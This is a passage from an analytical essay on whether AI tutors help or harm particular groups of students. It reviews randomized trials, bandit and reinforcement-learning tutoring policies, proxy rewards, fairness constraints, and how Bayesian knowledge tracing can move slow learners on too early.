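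The other explanation is chance. With 15 instructors in each group, random assignment will leave some differences between the groups. Instructors set their own grading standards and decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online. A few strict graders in one group could lower its average grade, and a few instructors who set little online work could lower its participation. Having thousands of students doesn't solve this problem, because students in a section share an instructor.

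This objection applies a little less to the result for first-generation students. A strict grader lowers the grades of everyone in the section, so comparing students within the same sections removes much of the instructor's influence. But Liu and colleagues describe the evidence that effects differed between groups as generally limited, and first-generation status was one of several characteristics they examined. The result is a reason to look at these students in the next trial, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of what they lost.

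The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring in the usual sense, because the chatbot answered questions directly by default. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guides students towards the answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

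Students in the bottom quarter by high-school grades generally used the chatbot more than those in higher quarters, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. If direct answers harm the students who rely on them, the weakest students could be the most exposed. This is hard to test with the Maryland data because students used the chatbot so little overall.

Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the study's authors, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university is still holding off on offering the chatbot more widely, which seems reasonable on this evidence. The trial doesn't establish that the chatbot harmed students, but it shows no sign of a benefit that would justify a quick rollout.

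Other university trials have not found the same loss. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a chatbot that also drew on course materials, in an introductory marketing course, and found no significant effect on academic performance, interest or confidence. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to study with a textbook alone or with a textbook and an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students did better with unrestricted access than when they had to read on their own first, so restricting access as a safeguard can reduce the benefit.

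### Same model, different instructions in Turkey

A trial in a Turkish high school is a clearer example of average harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students one of three kinds of support while they practised mathematics. One group used a standard chat interface to GPT-4. A second used the same model, which had been given teachers' guidance on each problem and instructions to offer hints instead of answers. The control group had only its usual books and notes. All students then took an exam without AI.

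The standard version of GPT-4 improved performance during practice by 48%, and the version with safeguards improved it by 127%. But on the exam, students who had practised with the standard version scored 17% lower than the control group. This result drew attention when Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) first reported the trial. The safeguards largely removed the loss but did not produce a clear gain over books and notes.

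The standard version did absolute harm on average, and its users also had a comparative shortfall because a better version of the tutor was available. This evidence is stronger than the Maryland result because these students used the AI during supervised practice and took a common exam.

A school that chooses the safer version has good reason to expect less harm than from the standard one. But an average effect close to zero can combine gains for some students with losses for others, so some groups of its students might still be harmed.

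Results can depend on how the practice is designed as well as on the instructions given to the model. In a trial led by the economist Philip Oreopoulos and described by FutureEd, students who combined an AI tutor with repeated practice on the same skill scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later than students with conventional computerized instruction. AI tutoring alone did not produce that advantage. With an average gain this small, even modest losses among a minority of students would be easy to miss.

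### A British tutor with a human checking every message

Some trials remove the failures most likely to harm particular students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a language-model tutor with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When students answered a question incorrectly on Eedi's mathematics platform, some received a prewritten hint and others entered a chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

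The most demanding outcome was whether students could answer the first question on the next topic. They did so 66.2% of the time after help from LearnLM, 60.7% after help from a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points (interval −1.4 to 12.4), so it may have been no better than they were. Its advantage over hints was much more certain.

These averages pool all 165 students, and an estimate for a small group of them would be extremely imprecise. Since every student received some kind of help from the platform, the trial also can't show whether any of them did worse than they would have with no help.

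The human tutors' edits are more revealing about who might lose from such a tutor. The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. When they later reviewed their changes, they found only five factual errors among 3,617 drafted messages, and nothing harmful or risky. The most common reason for an edit was pacing, at 44.3%. LearnLM would keep asking questions after a student had run out of patience, and the human tutor stepped in before the student gave up. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone.

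Without a human supervising LearnLM's chats, some students in the trial might have stopped working. Students who become frustrated quickly would be the most likely to lose out, and they may also be the ones who struggle most with mathematics, though the trial didn't test this. The good average result applies to LearnLM with a supervisor. An unsupervised version could have a similar average, because most messages needed no change, and still do much worse for the students whose conversations needed human help.

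The LearnLM Team included supervision in the trial for safety, which was a reasonable precaution with schoolchildren. But this means a school can't use the result to predict what happens when students use the tutor alone. Most of the human tutors said the system's most useful feature was letting them support several students at once. As each tutor supports more students, each conversation gets less attention, and supervision is likely to protect students less.

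### Who gained most in other trials

Stronger students also gained more in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a World Bank trial of an after-school programme in which students in their first year of senior secondary school practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot powered by GPT-4. English scores rose by 0.23 SD. Students gained across the range of starting ability, but the effects were largest for girls and for those who already did well at school.

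The gap between students with higher and lower prior achievement widened, but there was no sign that the weaker students were worse off. As with Mindspark in Delhi, the sessions added to school lessons instead of replacing them. This made losses less likely than in Sierra Leone.

Two trials from Africa are not enough to establish a general rule. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* notes that beginners and students at lower-tier schools in the Python course mentioned earlier gained most from the adaptive version of the tutor. In the British trials of a science tutor, disadvantaged pupils gained about as much as their classmates.

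The most striking advantage for weaker students came in an online reading experiment, where stronger students appeared to do worse with AI tools. Researchers gave 195 college-aged participants passages adapted from the ACT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant read some passages with AI tools and one without. The four tools were a summary that replaced the full passage, an outline that divided the text under headings, a chatbot that answered questions, and a Socratic chatbot that discussed the passage by asking questions.

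On average, the tools helped weaker readers and hurt stronger ones, as the researchers had predicted. If the finding holds, the effect changes sign depending on reading ability.

But the way the researchers grouped participants could produce this pattern even if the tools had no effect. In the main analysis, they classed participants as weak or strong readers by their score on the passage without AI, then compared that same score with their scores on the other passages. Suppose two people would each normally answer seven out of ten questions correctly. On the passage without AI, one has bad luck and scores five, while the other has good luck and scores nine. Both will probably score about seven on the next passage, so the first person appears to gain two points from the AI tool and the second appears to lose two.

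This is regression to the mean. The researchers say their randomized design keeps it small, but randomizing the order of the passages doesn't remove it, because the same score, lucky or unlucky, is used both to group participants and as the point of comparison. To check, they repeated the analysis with participants grouped by their average score on all the passages, and again with participants grouped by their scores on college entrance exams taken one to five years earlier. The entrance exams are the more convincing check because luck on the day of the experiment could not affect them.

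Stronger readers still did worse with the summary, probably because it left out details they would have understood from the full text, and weaker readers still did better with the Socratic chatbot. Other results became much weaker. The summary and the outline no longer significantly helped weaker readers, and the question-answering chatbot had no significant effect on either group. The outline still significantly hurt stronger readers when the researchers divided participants by average score, but not when they used the entrance exams. The estimated effect of the Socratic chatbot on stronger readers was negative in every analysis but not always statistically significant.

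The strongest evidence of a loss therefore comes from a summary, which is not really a tutor. The Socratic chatbot result is more relevant here, and gives reasonable evidence that a conversational tutor can help weaker readers and slight evidence that it can hinder stronger ones. The researchers suggest that the discussion may distract readers who already understand a passage.

Neither result is strong evidence about learning over time, because participants used each tool once and answered questions about the passage they had just read. They were paid volunteers, and even the weaker readers tended to have entrance exam scores above the national average. Students who really struggle to read might respond differently, and a Socratic chatbot gives them even more text to read.

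The experiment shows why it would be a mistake to check only the students who are behind. In Sierra Leone the worry is about the weakest students, but the possible losses in this experiment were among the strongest readers, whom a school concerned about gaps would be least likely to examine.

### How much of the research covers subgroups

AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the November Stanford review mentioned earlier, counts 52 papers that provide causal evidence about generative AI in education, up from 20 in its March edition. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all came with caveats. Some of the 52 papers study tools for teachers rather than tutors for students. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, reports that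 the evidence for teachers is more encouraging and that time savings are easier to demonstrate than gains in student learning.

The number of causal studies is a poor guide to how much researchers know about particular groups of students. The March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers, and concluded that the causal studies had left effects on educational equity largely unexamined. It also noted that much of the research involved adults, short-term outcomes or artificial conditions, such as a single 20-minute session. A study that short could easily miss a harm that builds up over a school year.

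Since then, the evidence has moved only slightly closer to ordinary classrooms. The November update included five causal studies of AI tools for students in American schools, up from none in the March edition. AI Hub for Education warns against generalizing the findings broadly across these schools. An American district that wanted to know how a language-model tutor would affect its English learners would find at most five American studies in that collection, and could use only those with enough English learners to report their results separately.

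## How can optimizing the average hurt some students?

Many AI tutors adjust how they teach as they collect data from students. A developer chooses a measure of success, and an algorithm searches for the teaching choices that produce the highest average across all students. If those choices suit most students but not all, the tutor can improve on average while getting worse for a minority.

### How a tutor learns a policy

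To learn from data, a tutor needs a set of actions and a reward. The actions are its options at a given point, such as the five hints it could show after a wrong answer. The reward is the number the algorithm is designed to maximize, for example 1 if the student's second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The simplest method is a multi-armed bandit, which tries each action on many students and then favours the one with the highest average reward. For example, the CK-12 science platform described earlier first picked help at random for several months. Schmucker and colleagues then used the records to find the best action for each question.

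Other bandits adjust as results come in, such as Thompson sampling, which Li, Yee and colleagues (2023) study in *Getting too personal(ized)*. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible success rates for every action, draws a value at random from each range, and uses the action with the highest draw. Actions with few results have wide ranges, so some students still receive them. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and almost everyone gets the same action.

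A contextual bandit also uses the tutor's information about the student, x. An ordinary bandit searches for the action a whose reward, r_a, has the highest expected value across all students, E[r_a], whereas a contextual bandit searches for the action with the highest expected reward among students like this one, E[r_a | x].

Reinforcement learning extends this to a series of choices where each affects the next. An easy problem may bring a right answer now but leave the student less ready for a harder one later, so the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole series.

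### A policy that wins on average

Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies. Policy A has the effects from the earlier 80/20 example, and policy B's effects are also invented. All effects are relative to having no tutor.

| Policy | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | +0.20 SD | −0.10 SD | +0.14 SD |
| B for everyone | +0.12 SD | +0.12 SD | +0.12 SD |
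| A for the majority, B for the minority | +0.20 SD | +0.12 SD | +0.184 SD |

An ordinary bandit with enough data picks A. The minority then suffers an absolute harm of 0.10 SD and does 0.22 SD worse than it would have with B. With these effects, the bandit would switch to B only if the minority made up more than about 27% of students.

The combination in the last row has a higher average than A, so the harm here comes from giving everyone the same policy. Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2024) similarly defend these algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, arguing that if treating students differently would help one group without hurting another, an algorithm that maximizes expected scores should learn to do it.

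That is right in principle, but it assumes the algorithm can distinguish the two groups. Someone has to record the characteristic that separates them, or something closely related to it, and students from both groups have to be taught under both policies.

Detecting these effects also takes a large sample. If students are individually assigned at random, an 80% chance of detecting the 0.22 SD difference between A and B in the minority would require about 325 minority students on each policy, or about 3,200 students in total. Showing that A leaves the minority worse off than no tutor is harder, because that effect is only 0.10 SD. It would require nearly 1,600 minority students with A and as many without a tutor, or about 15,700 students in total.

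By the same calculation, detecting the 0.02 SD difference in the overall averages would take about 78,000 students. A developer could therefore discover that the minority needs B long before establishing which policy is better on average. But a developer who looked only at averages would never compare A and B within the minority. A bandit that adjusts as it goes also makes this comparison harder, because once nearly everyone receives A, very few minority students still receive B.

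The average also covers only the students whose data the developer uses. Schmucker and colleagues reasonably left out practice sessions with fewer than five answered questions, so that early dropouts would not distort the results. But this meant that students who gave up quickly had no influence on which help the platform chose.

### When personalizing backfires

Li and colleagues used simulations to test whether a developer should give the algorithm every available fact about each student. The simulations had up to 1,000 students, two versions of a lesson, and between one and ten student characteristics. They ran each simulation 1,000 times.

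In one scenario, the two versions had success rates of 40% and 60% for every student. In another, those rates were reversed for half of the students, so each group did better with a different version. The contextual bandit outperformed the ordinary bandit in the second scenario, where the right choice depended on the student's group. In the first scenario, it learned more slowly because it also tested characteristics that made no difference. Its average result there for the last 50 of 1,000 students was only about as good as the ordinary bandit's average for all 1,000.

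These losses were fairly small overall but uneven. Li and colleagues found that when some characteristics were rarer than others, irrelevant information did more harm to students with the rarer ones, because the algorithm had data on fewer similar students. For example, if the same hint is best for everyone, a tutor that uses information about whether a student is learning English may take longer to settle on that hint for English learners than for their classmates.

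Leaving out a student characteristic is also risky, because an algorithm can learn to ignore an irrelevant characteristic but cannot discover that a missing one matters. In another set of simulations, *Balancing Student Success and Inferring Personalized Effects in Dynamic Experiments* found that contextual bandits improved outcomes for every subgroup. Such simulations assume a pattern of effects, so whether to include a characteristic depends on how often the best action actually differs between students.

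### Rewards that stand in for learning

An AI tutor has to choose hints long before the end-of-year exam, so developers need a reward they can measure sooner. CK-12's designers told Schmucker and colleagues that they wanted to promote knowledge and engagement. The platform can't measure either directly, so the researchers compared seven substitutes, including whether the student's second attempt was correct and an estimate of the student's ability based on first attempts throughout the session.

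These two substitute measures can favour different kinds of help. On one biology question about membrane proteins, 77% of students who saw an explanatory paragraph got their second attempt right, compared with 69% of those who saw a short hint about the prefix "mono-". But students who saw the hint had higher ability estimates at the end of the session, though the difference was within the margin of error. Another hint and a set of definitions did worse than no help. About 26% of students got the question right after seeing either one, compared with 31% of those who received no help.

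Schmucker and colleagues measured this trade-off across 178 biology questions for which the choice of help made a detectable difference to ability.

| What the policy maximized | Second attempts correct | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random help) | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Second attempt | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| A mix, 40% second attempt and 60% ability | 63.7% | 0.332 |

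By these estimates, a developer who rewarded only correct second attempts would give up about 44% of the possible improvement in ability over random help. The margin of error on each ability figure is about 0.11, so the 44% figure is very uncertain.

Across all 1,336 biology questions in the analysis, the trade-off nearly disappears, with ability at 0.101 for the second-attempt policy and 0.105 for the ability policy. This small gap is only weak reassurance, because the two policies must have made the same choice on many questions. Ability estimates are noisy, and when the data for a question were too weak to show which help was best for ability, the researchers' method chose the help that was best for second attempts.

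A poor proxy harms particular students if it is more misleading for them than for others. Help that nearly gives away the answer may raise second-attempt scores without teaching much. If so, students who make more mistakes would lose the most, because the platform shows this help only after a wrong answer. This is plausible, but Schmucker and colleagues did not report the trade-off separately for weaker and stronger students.

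The tutor that Ruan and colleagues built to teach children about volume used a reward with a different flaw. Most of the reward came from an eight-question test that children took before and after the lesson. A question that a child got wrong before and right afterwards counted as a gain, but one that went from right to wrong counted as zero. If a child learned to answer three questions but lost the ability to answer three others, the tutor would therefore get the same reward from the test as if the child had lost none. The reward also included a penalty of 8 points if a child quit, equal to the largest possible gain on the test, which should discourage the algorithm from sacrificing children who were about to give up.

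In the Taipei Python trial, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Angel Chung and colleagues set a target difficulty for each estimated skill level. The algorithm earned 1 point for choosing a problem at the target difficulty and lost a quarter of a point for each level it was off. The reward did not include test scores. The researchers set the skill thresholds by hand, using data from a pilot study.

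When Chung and colleagues gave this reward to a different learning algorithm in a simulation, it learned to choose the hardest problems every time. Their model of students assumes that people learn faster from harder problems, so a simulated student given only the hardest ones would soon be ready for them, but real beginners might quit before then. Chung and colleagues noticed this and added a larger penalty for starting with problems that are too hard.

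Their own algorithm did well in the simulation but served slow learners less well than fast ones. It earned 0.975 points per problem for fast learners and 0.903 for slow learners. An ideal version, given each student's true learning speed, earned 0.988 for fast learners and 0.975 for slow learners. The slow learners also received harder problems than the ideal version would have given them. This is weak evidence because the simulated test group had only ten students, but the overall score of 0.942 would hide this kind of difference.

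### The largest test of personalized help

The best evidence against the worry that optimizing the average hurts some students also comes from CK-12. In a live test covering 166,000 practice sessions, the learned policy, which chose help by its average effect, beat random help in all six science courses. In biology, it raised the share of correct second attempts from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which students reached the target of ten right answers from 67.6% to 71.2%.

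Schmucker and colleagues then asked whether the help that was best on average was also best for individual students. Their analysis used data from 420,000 of the million students in their dataset and covered 1,753 questions and about 7,500 actions. They used a statistical model called a causal forest to predict, from 20 facts about each student, who would do better with an action other than the one that was best on average. They then tested whether following those predictions would work better than giving everyone the same help.

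Personalization almost never produced a significant improvement. It significantly improved second attempts for three actions and estimated ability for one, but did not significantly improve session completion or the mixed reward.

For 8% of actions, the effect on a student's ability at the end of the session depended on their ability beforehand. But personalization can improve on a single policy only if different actions are better for different students. If a paragraph helps one student much more than a hint would, and helps another slightly more, both should get the paragraph. On this evidence, situations like policies A and B are rare when a tutor is choosing between hints for a science question.

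The result has limits, some of which Schmucker and colleagues acknowledge. Every outcome came from a single practice session, and most questions tested recall. A hint that helps a student remember a definition today may have quite different effects on which students understand the topic months later.

The analysis used 20 facts about students, including response times, past accuracy and the number of sessions completed, but not language, disability, age, gender or family income. Some of the omitted characteristics may be related to past accuracy, but the analysis can't show whether English learners needed different help than classmates with the same scores. A 2022 study by Leite and others, which Schmucker and colleagues cite, found that the effects of recommended videos in an algebra course varied with both prior knowledge and socioeconomic factors.

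The headline numbers also make the data on each action look more plentiful than they were. The membrane protein question had roughly 900 students per action. A minority of 20% would be about 180 students per action, so the difference between two actions would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A 10-point loss in that group would be barely detectable in a single test, and running thousands of tests requires a stricter threshold. Some questions had as few as 100 students per action.

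Small losses could also add up. The learned policy chose a paragraph from the lesson for about half of the biology questions. If these paragraphs lowered English learners' results by one percentage point each time, no test of a single action would detect it, but the same students would be harmed repeatedly. Schmucker and colleagues suggest pooling similar actions in future work, for example by comparing all hints with all definitions, which would test this possibility much better.

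The study also compares only the help that CK-12 already had. If none of the hints works for a group of students, personalizing the choice between them will not help that group. Schmucker and colleagues conclude that writing better hints would probably do more good than a more complex policy, which seems right for their platform. It is less clear that the finding extends to bigger decisions, such as how fast a student moves through a course.

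### Reinforcement learning and weaker students

Two trials of tutors that learned over many steps point in an encouraging direction, since beginners or low scorers appeared to gain the most.

Ruan and colleagues randomly assigned 339 children in grades 3 to 5 to a plain version of their volume lesson or to one with a story and an AI guide. Whenever a child sent a message, the guide could give a direct hint, ask a guiding question, offer encouragement or reply with a smiley face. It chose based on eight facts, including the child's grade, test score before the lesson, math anxiety and number of failed attempts.

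Average scores rose by 0.84 points out of 8 with the guide and 0.44 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Children who started with 0 to 2 points gained about 2 points on average with the guide, and their advantage over similar children without it appeared larger than in the other groups.

The researchers then held the guide's policy fixed and tested it with 35 new children. The lowest scorers again seemed to benefit most, but this comparison involved seven children with the guide and about five without. The difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of groups examined. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the guide may help the weakest students without harming others. The results are consistent with that, but a loss could easily go undetected in groups this small. The plain version also had no story or hints, so the trial can't show how much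 of any benefit came from the learned policy.

An analysis of the policy found that it relied mainly on the child's starting score and anxiety. Children with higher scores were more likely to get direct hints. The guide therefore treated children differently, but this doesn't show that the differences helped. Schmucker and colleagues describe a related study by Nie, Reuel and Brunskill (2023), which used data from 270 participants to compare a personalized policy with one that ignored student characteristics. The two policies had similar estimated effects.

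The Taipei trial was larger and measured learning over a longer period. It enrolled 1,047 students from ten high schools in a five-month course, and the main analysis included 770 of them. On a paper exam without AI, students who had received problems in an adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher than those who had received them in a fixed order from easy to hard.

| Group | Effect of adaptive order | p-value |
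|---|---|---|
| Beginners | +0.215 SD | 0.012 |
| Some prior Python skill | +0.008 SD | 0.941 |
| Lower-tier schools | +0.173 SD | 0.045 |
| Higher-tier schools | +0.039 SD | 0.752 |

The adaptive order raised the average and seems to have narrowed the gap between beginners and more experienced students. The evidence that beginners gained more is suggestive (p = 0.066 in a direct test of the difference between the two groups), and the evidence that lower-tier schools gained more is weak (p = 0.328).

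For students with prior skill, the interval runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.2 SD, so a moderate loss compared with the fixed order is still possible. A pilot study also suggested that harder problems may help experienced students more than beginners. But the relevant analysis included only 28 students, and the estimated effect of harder problems on beginners was still slightly positive, so the study is not evidence of harm.

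Chung and colleagues left 154 final-year students out of the main analysis because technical delays left the algorithm active for only about half of their course. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion removed students who apparently did not benefit. With them included, the overall effect falls to 0.114 SD and is no longer statistically significant at the usual level.

The Hechinger Report points out that the students had volunteered for a course that could help with college applications, and many were highly motivated and had well-educated parents. Beginners in this trial were new to Python but not necessarily weak students. It is unclear whether the same tutor would help students who are behind at school.

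### Changing what the tutor maximizes

Developers can also protect minorities by changing the objective. Suppose a third policy, C, gives the majority +0.15 SD and the minority +0.05 SD. If the tutor has to use one policy for everyone, three reasonable objectives lead to three different choices.

| Objective | Choice | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | +0.20 SD | −0.10 SD | +0.14 SD |
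| Highest average with no group below zero | C | +0.15 SD | +0.05 SD | +0.13 SD |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B | +0.12 SD | +0.12 SD | +0.12 SD |

A floor, as in the second row, addresses absolute harm most directly. It rules out policies that leave a group worse off, then picks the one with the highest average gain from those that remain. This only works if zero represents the result of ordinary teaching. A platform that only compares its own policies with one another can set a floor relative to its current version, but that comparison doesn't reveal whether the current version already does harm.

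Maximizing the result of the worst-off group gives more protection but can greatly reduce everyone else's gains. Under this rule, a school would reject a policy that gave the majority +0.50 SD and the minority +0.11 SD in favour of B, which gives the minority 0.01 SD more and the majority 0.38 SD less. I expect few schools would want that.

 

Both objectives depend on estimates, and a policy can look safe for a small group by chance. A stricter approach is to adopt a new policy only when the data show with high confidence that it meets the requirement. Developers can use one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it, since a policy tends to look too good on the data used to choose it. If the candidate fails, the tutor keeps its current policy.

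*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents RobinHood, an algorithm of this general kind. The user defines what counts as unfair and sets a limit on the probability of getting an unfair policy, and the researchers prove that the algorithm stays within that limit. They tested it on a tutoring system with real users and several definitions of fairness, and on data about loans and criminal reoffending.

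How well the guarantee protects students depends on the definition it uses. A rule requiring similar results across groups would allow a policy that harms every group equally, whereas a minimum result for each group would not.

To show with 95% confidence that policy C does not harm the minority, a developer would need about 2,200 minority students using C and as many without a tutor, even if the estimated effect were exactly +0.05 SD. For policy B, with an estimated effect of +0.12 SD, the developer would need about 380 in each group. The requirement therefore favours policies that clearly benefit the minority, but it can also block good policies for groups too small to provide the evidence. If the current policy is doing harm, keeping it prolongs that harm.

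### What protection costs

Constraints that protect groups of students can lower the average gain. In the example, a floor lowers it by 0.01 SD, and protecting the worst-off group lowers it by 0.02 SD. Metevier and colleagues report that their fair policies performed competitively with those of other bandit algorithms in all three applications, so the loss need not be large. It could be much larger if protecting a very small group meant rejecting a policy that helped everyone else. In that case, it would make more sense to keep that group on the old version than to withhold the new one from the whole school.

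Someone who cares only about total learning will still prefer A to C. But students usually can't opt out of the software their school uses, which is a good reason to give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

Protecting weaker students can hold back stronger ones when the objective rewards small gaps, because a tutor can close a gap by teaching the strongest students less. A floor for every group avoids that incentive and protects strong students too. In Taipei, every student had to complete at least two problems at each of the three higher difficulty levels in each module, regardless of problem order. Simple rules like this can stop an algorithm that has underestimated students' ability from keeping them on easy work.

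Using demographic data raises a harder problem, because parents may reasonably object to a tutor that teaches their child differently because of ethnicity or family income. Li and colleagues' simulations also suggest that irrelevant characteristics can make the teaching worse. But a tutor does not need this information to protect a group. Policies B and C treat everyone the same way, so only the people evaluating the tutor would need to know who belongs to the minority. Where students need different teaching, prior skill or reading level will often be a better guide than a demographic label. Without any data on group membership, though, a developer cannot check whether the tutor meets the floor.

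## What happens when the tutor misjudges a student?

An AI tutor with a sensible objective can still teach a student badly if it misjudges what the student knows. An overestimate moves the student on before they learn the skill, while an underestimate wastes their time on problems they can already solve. Averages can hide these errors because overestimates for some students can cancel out underestimates for others.

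### How a tutor estimates knowledge

Many intelligent tutoring systems use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats each skill as something a student either knows or doesn't know. After every answer, it updates an estimate of the probability that the student knows the skill. Neural networks predict students' answers better, but *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) reports that the older Bayesian method remains the most used in practice.

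Four parameters control the updates. The table shows three sets of values that Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) used in simulations in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*. One set describes invented slow learners, another describes invented fast learners, and the pooled set comes from fitting a single model to a mixture of both.

| Parameter | Slow learners | Fast learners | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
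| Chance of knowing the skill at the start | 0 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Chance of learning it from one problem | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.096 |
| Chance of a lucky guess without the skill | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.209 |
| Chance of a slip despite having the skill | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.203 |

Each update has two steps. First, the software compares how likely the answer would be from a student who knows the skill and from one who doesn't. If K is the current estimate, S the chance of a slip and G the chance of a lucky guess, the estimate after a right answer becomes

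K(1 − S) / (K(1 − S) + (1 − K)G)

and after a wrong answer it becomes

KS / (KS + (1 − K)(1 − G)).

Second, the software allows for the chance, T, that the student has just learned the skill from the problem. It raises the estimate by T times the remaining distance to 1.

Under the pooled model, the estimate for a student starts at 0.071. A right answer on the first problem raises it to 0.23, and the allowance for learning takes it to 0.30. Three more right answers raise it to 0.66, 0.89 and 0.97. A typical tutor ends practice once the estimate passes 0.95, so this student moves on after four problems. A wrong answer on the fourth problem would have lowered the estimate from 0.89 to 0.71, and practice would have continued.

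### Why slow learners move on too early

The pooled model puts a student's chance of learning from each problem at 0.096, which is too high for slow learners and too low for fast ones. The next table shows what each model estimates from the same run of right answers.

| Right answers in a row | Pooled model | Slow learner's true model | Fast learner's true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
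| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

After four right answers, the tutor treats a slow learner as 97% likely to know the skill when the true figure is 84%. About one in six slow learners with that record reached it by guessing and still needs practice. A fifth right answer would raise the true figure above 95%.

Only about 0.8% of slow learners would begin with four right answers, so most of the tutor's mistakes happen after longer records with a greater mix of right and wrong answers. But the cause is similar. A slow learner works through 20 problems on average before learning the skill, and a fast learner about three. Slow learners therefore have many more chances to guess several answers correctly in a row and move on without the skill.

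Doroudi and Brunskill simulated 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners under several mastery rules. Extra problems are those that students did after they had learned the skill.

| Mastery rule | Slow: moved on without the skill | Fast: moved on without the skill | Slow: extra problems | Fast: extra problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Separate true models | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
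| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The three-in-a-row rule, which ASSISTments has used, works worst for slow learners. It doesn't explicitly model the student, but it still requires the same evidence from everyone. Requiring five right answers nearly eliminates the problem, but it gives both slow and fast learners about five more unnecessary exercises per skill.

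The pooled model's result is less alarming than the gap between 5.5% and 0.3% makes it seem. With a threshold of 0.95, about 5% of students are expected to move on without the skill, which is close to the slow learners' 5.5%. The fast learners' rate was much lower because they practiced more than they needed to. Separate models would lower the slow learners' rate by 2.5 percentage points, so pooling's effect on slow learners accounts for about half of the gap.

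Small failures can still add up over a course. If a course has 20 separate skills and a slow learner has a 5.5% chance of missing each one, that student has a 68% chance of finishing with at least one gap. A fast learner, with a 0.3% chance of missing each skill, has a 6% chance. Where later skills build on earlier ones, the real difference could be larger, because a student who has missed one skill will probably find the next one harder.

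The pooled model is still much better than giving everyone the same amount of practice. Doroudi and Brunskill found that a fixed number of problems would produce an equally small gap only if students did an average of about 46 unnecessary problems each. Slow learners do worse under the pooled model than they would have under a better mastery rule that was available. The simulation doesn't show whether they do worse than they would with ordinary teaching, because it didn't include any.

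### When learning is gradual

Separate models work well in that simulation because the simulated students learn exactly as Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes, by going from not knowing a skill to knowing it in one step. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improve a little with each problem. They used the additive factor model, in which the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + γi)))

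where θ is the student's starting ability on the skill, γ is the learning rate and i counts the practice problems. Slow learners had a learning rate of 0.05 and fast learners 0.10.

Bayesian knowledge tracing did badly for both slow and fast learners. When a model fitted to both groups together classified a skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next problem correctly, and fast learners 60%. Fitting a separate model to each group lowered these figures to 45% and 56%. Requiring five right answers in a row raised them to 67% and 76%, but most of the gap between the groups remained.

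The reason is that a model with only two states has to treat gradual improvement as a mixture of knowing and slipping. The pooled model fitted to these students had a slip rate of 0.41, so it predicted that students who had mastered the skill would get 41% of their answers wrong. It therefore classified performance at about that level as mastery.

A tutor that used the additive factor model itself, estimating each student's ability and learning rate, brought both slow and fast learners to about 96%. But a slow learner with average starting ability would need about 99 problems on one skill to reach 95%, and a fast learner about 49. Few schools would assign that much practice. When students learn in one step, the same method left only 0.2% of slow learners without the skill, but it gave them 19 unnecessary problems on average, compared with 10 for fast learners. A rule that avoids releasing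 slow learners too early can therefore take up time they need for other topics.

All of these figures come from simulated students whose parameters the researchers chose. The simulations show how a mastery rule can fail slow learners, but they can't show how often this happens in schools or how much learning students lose.

### Early evidence from real students

Corbett and Anderson, who invented knowledge tracing, noticed the same pattern in their own students. *Knowledge tracing* (1994) reported that their model overestimated students who made many errors, in a passage Doroudi and Brunskill quote at length. Those students received more practice than their classmates but less than they needed, and did worse on the test than the model predicted. Above-average students received unnecessary practice and did better on the test than predicted.

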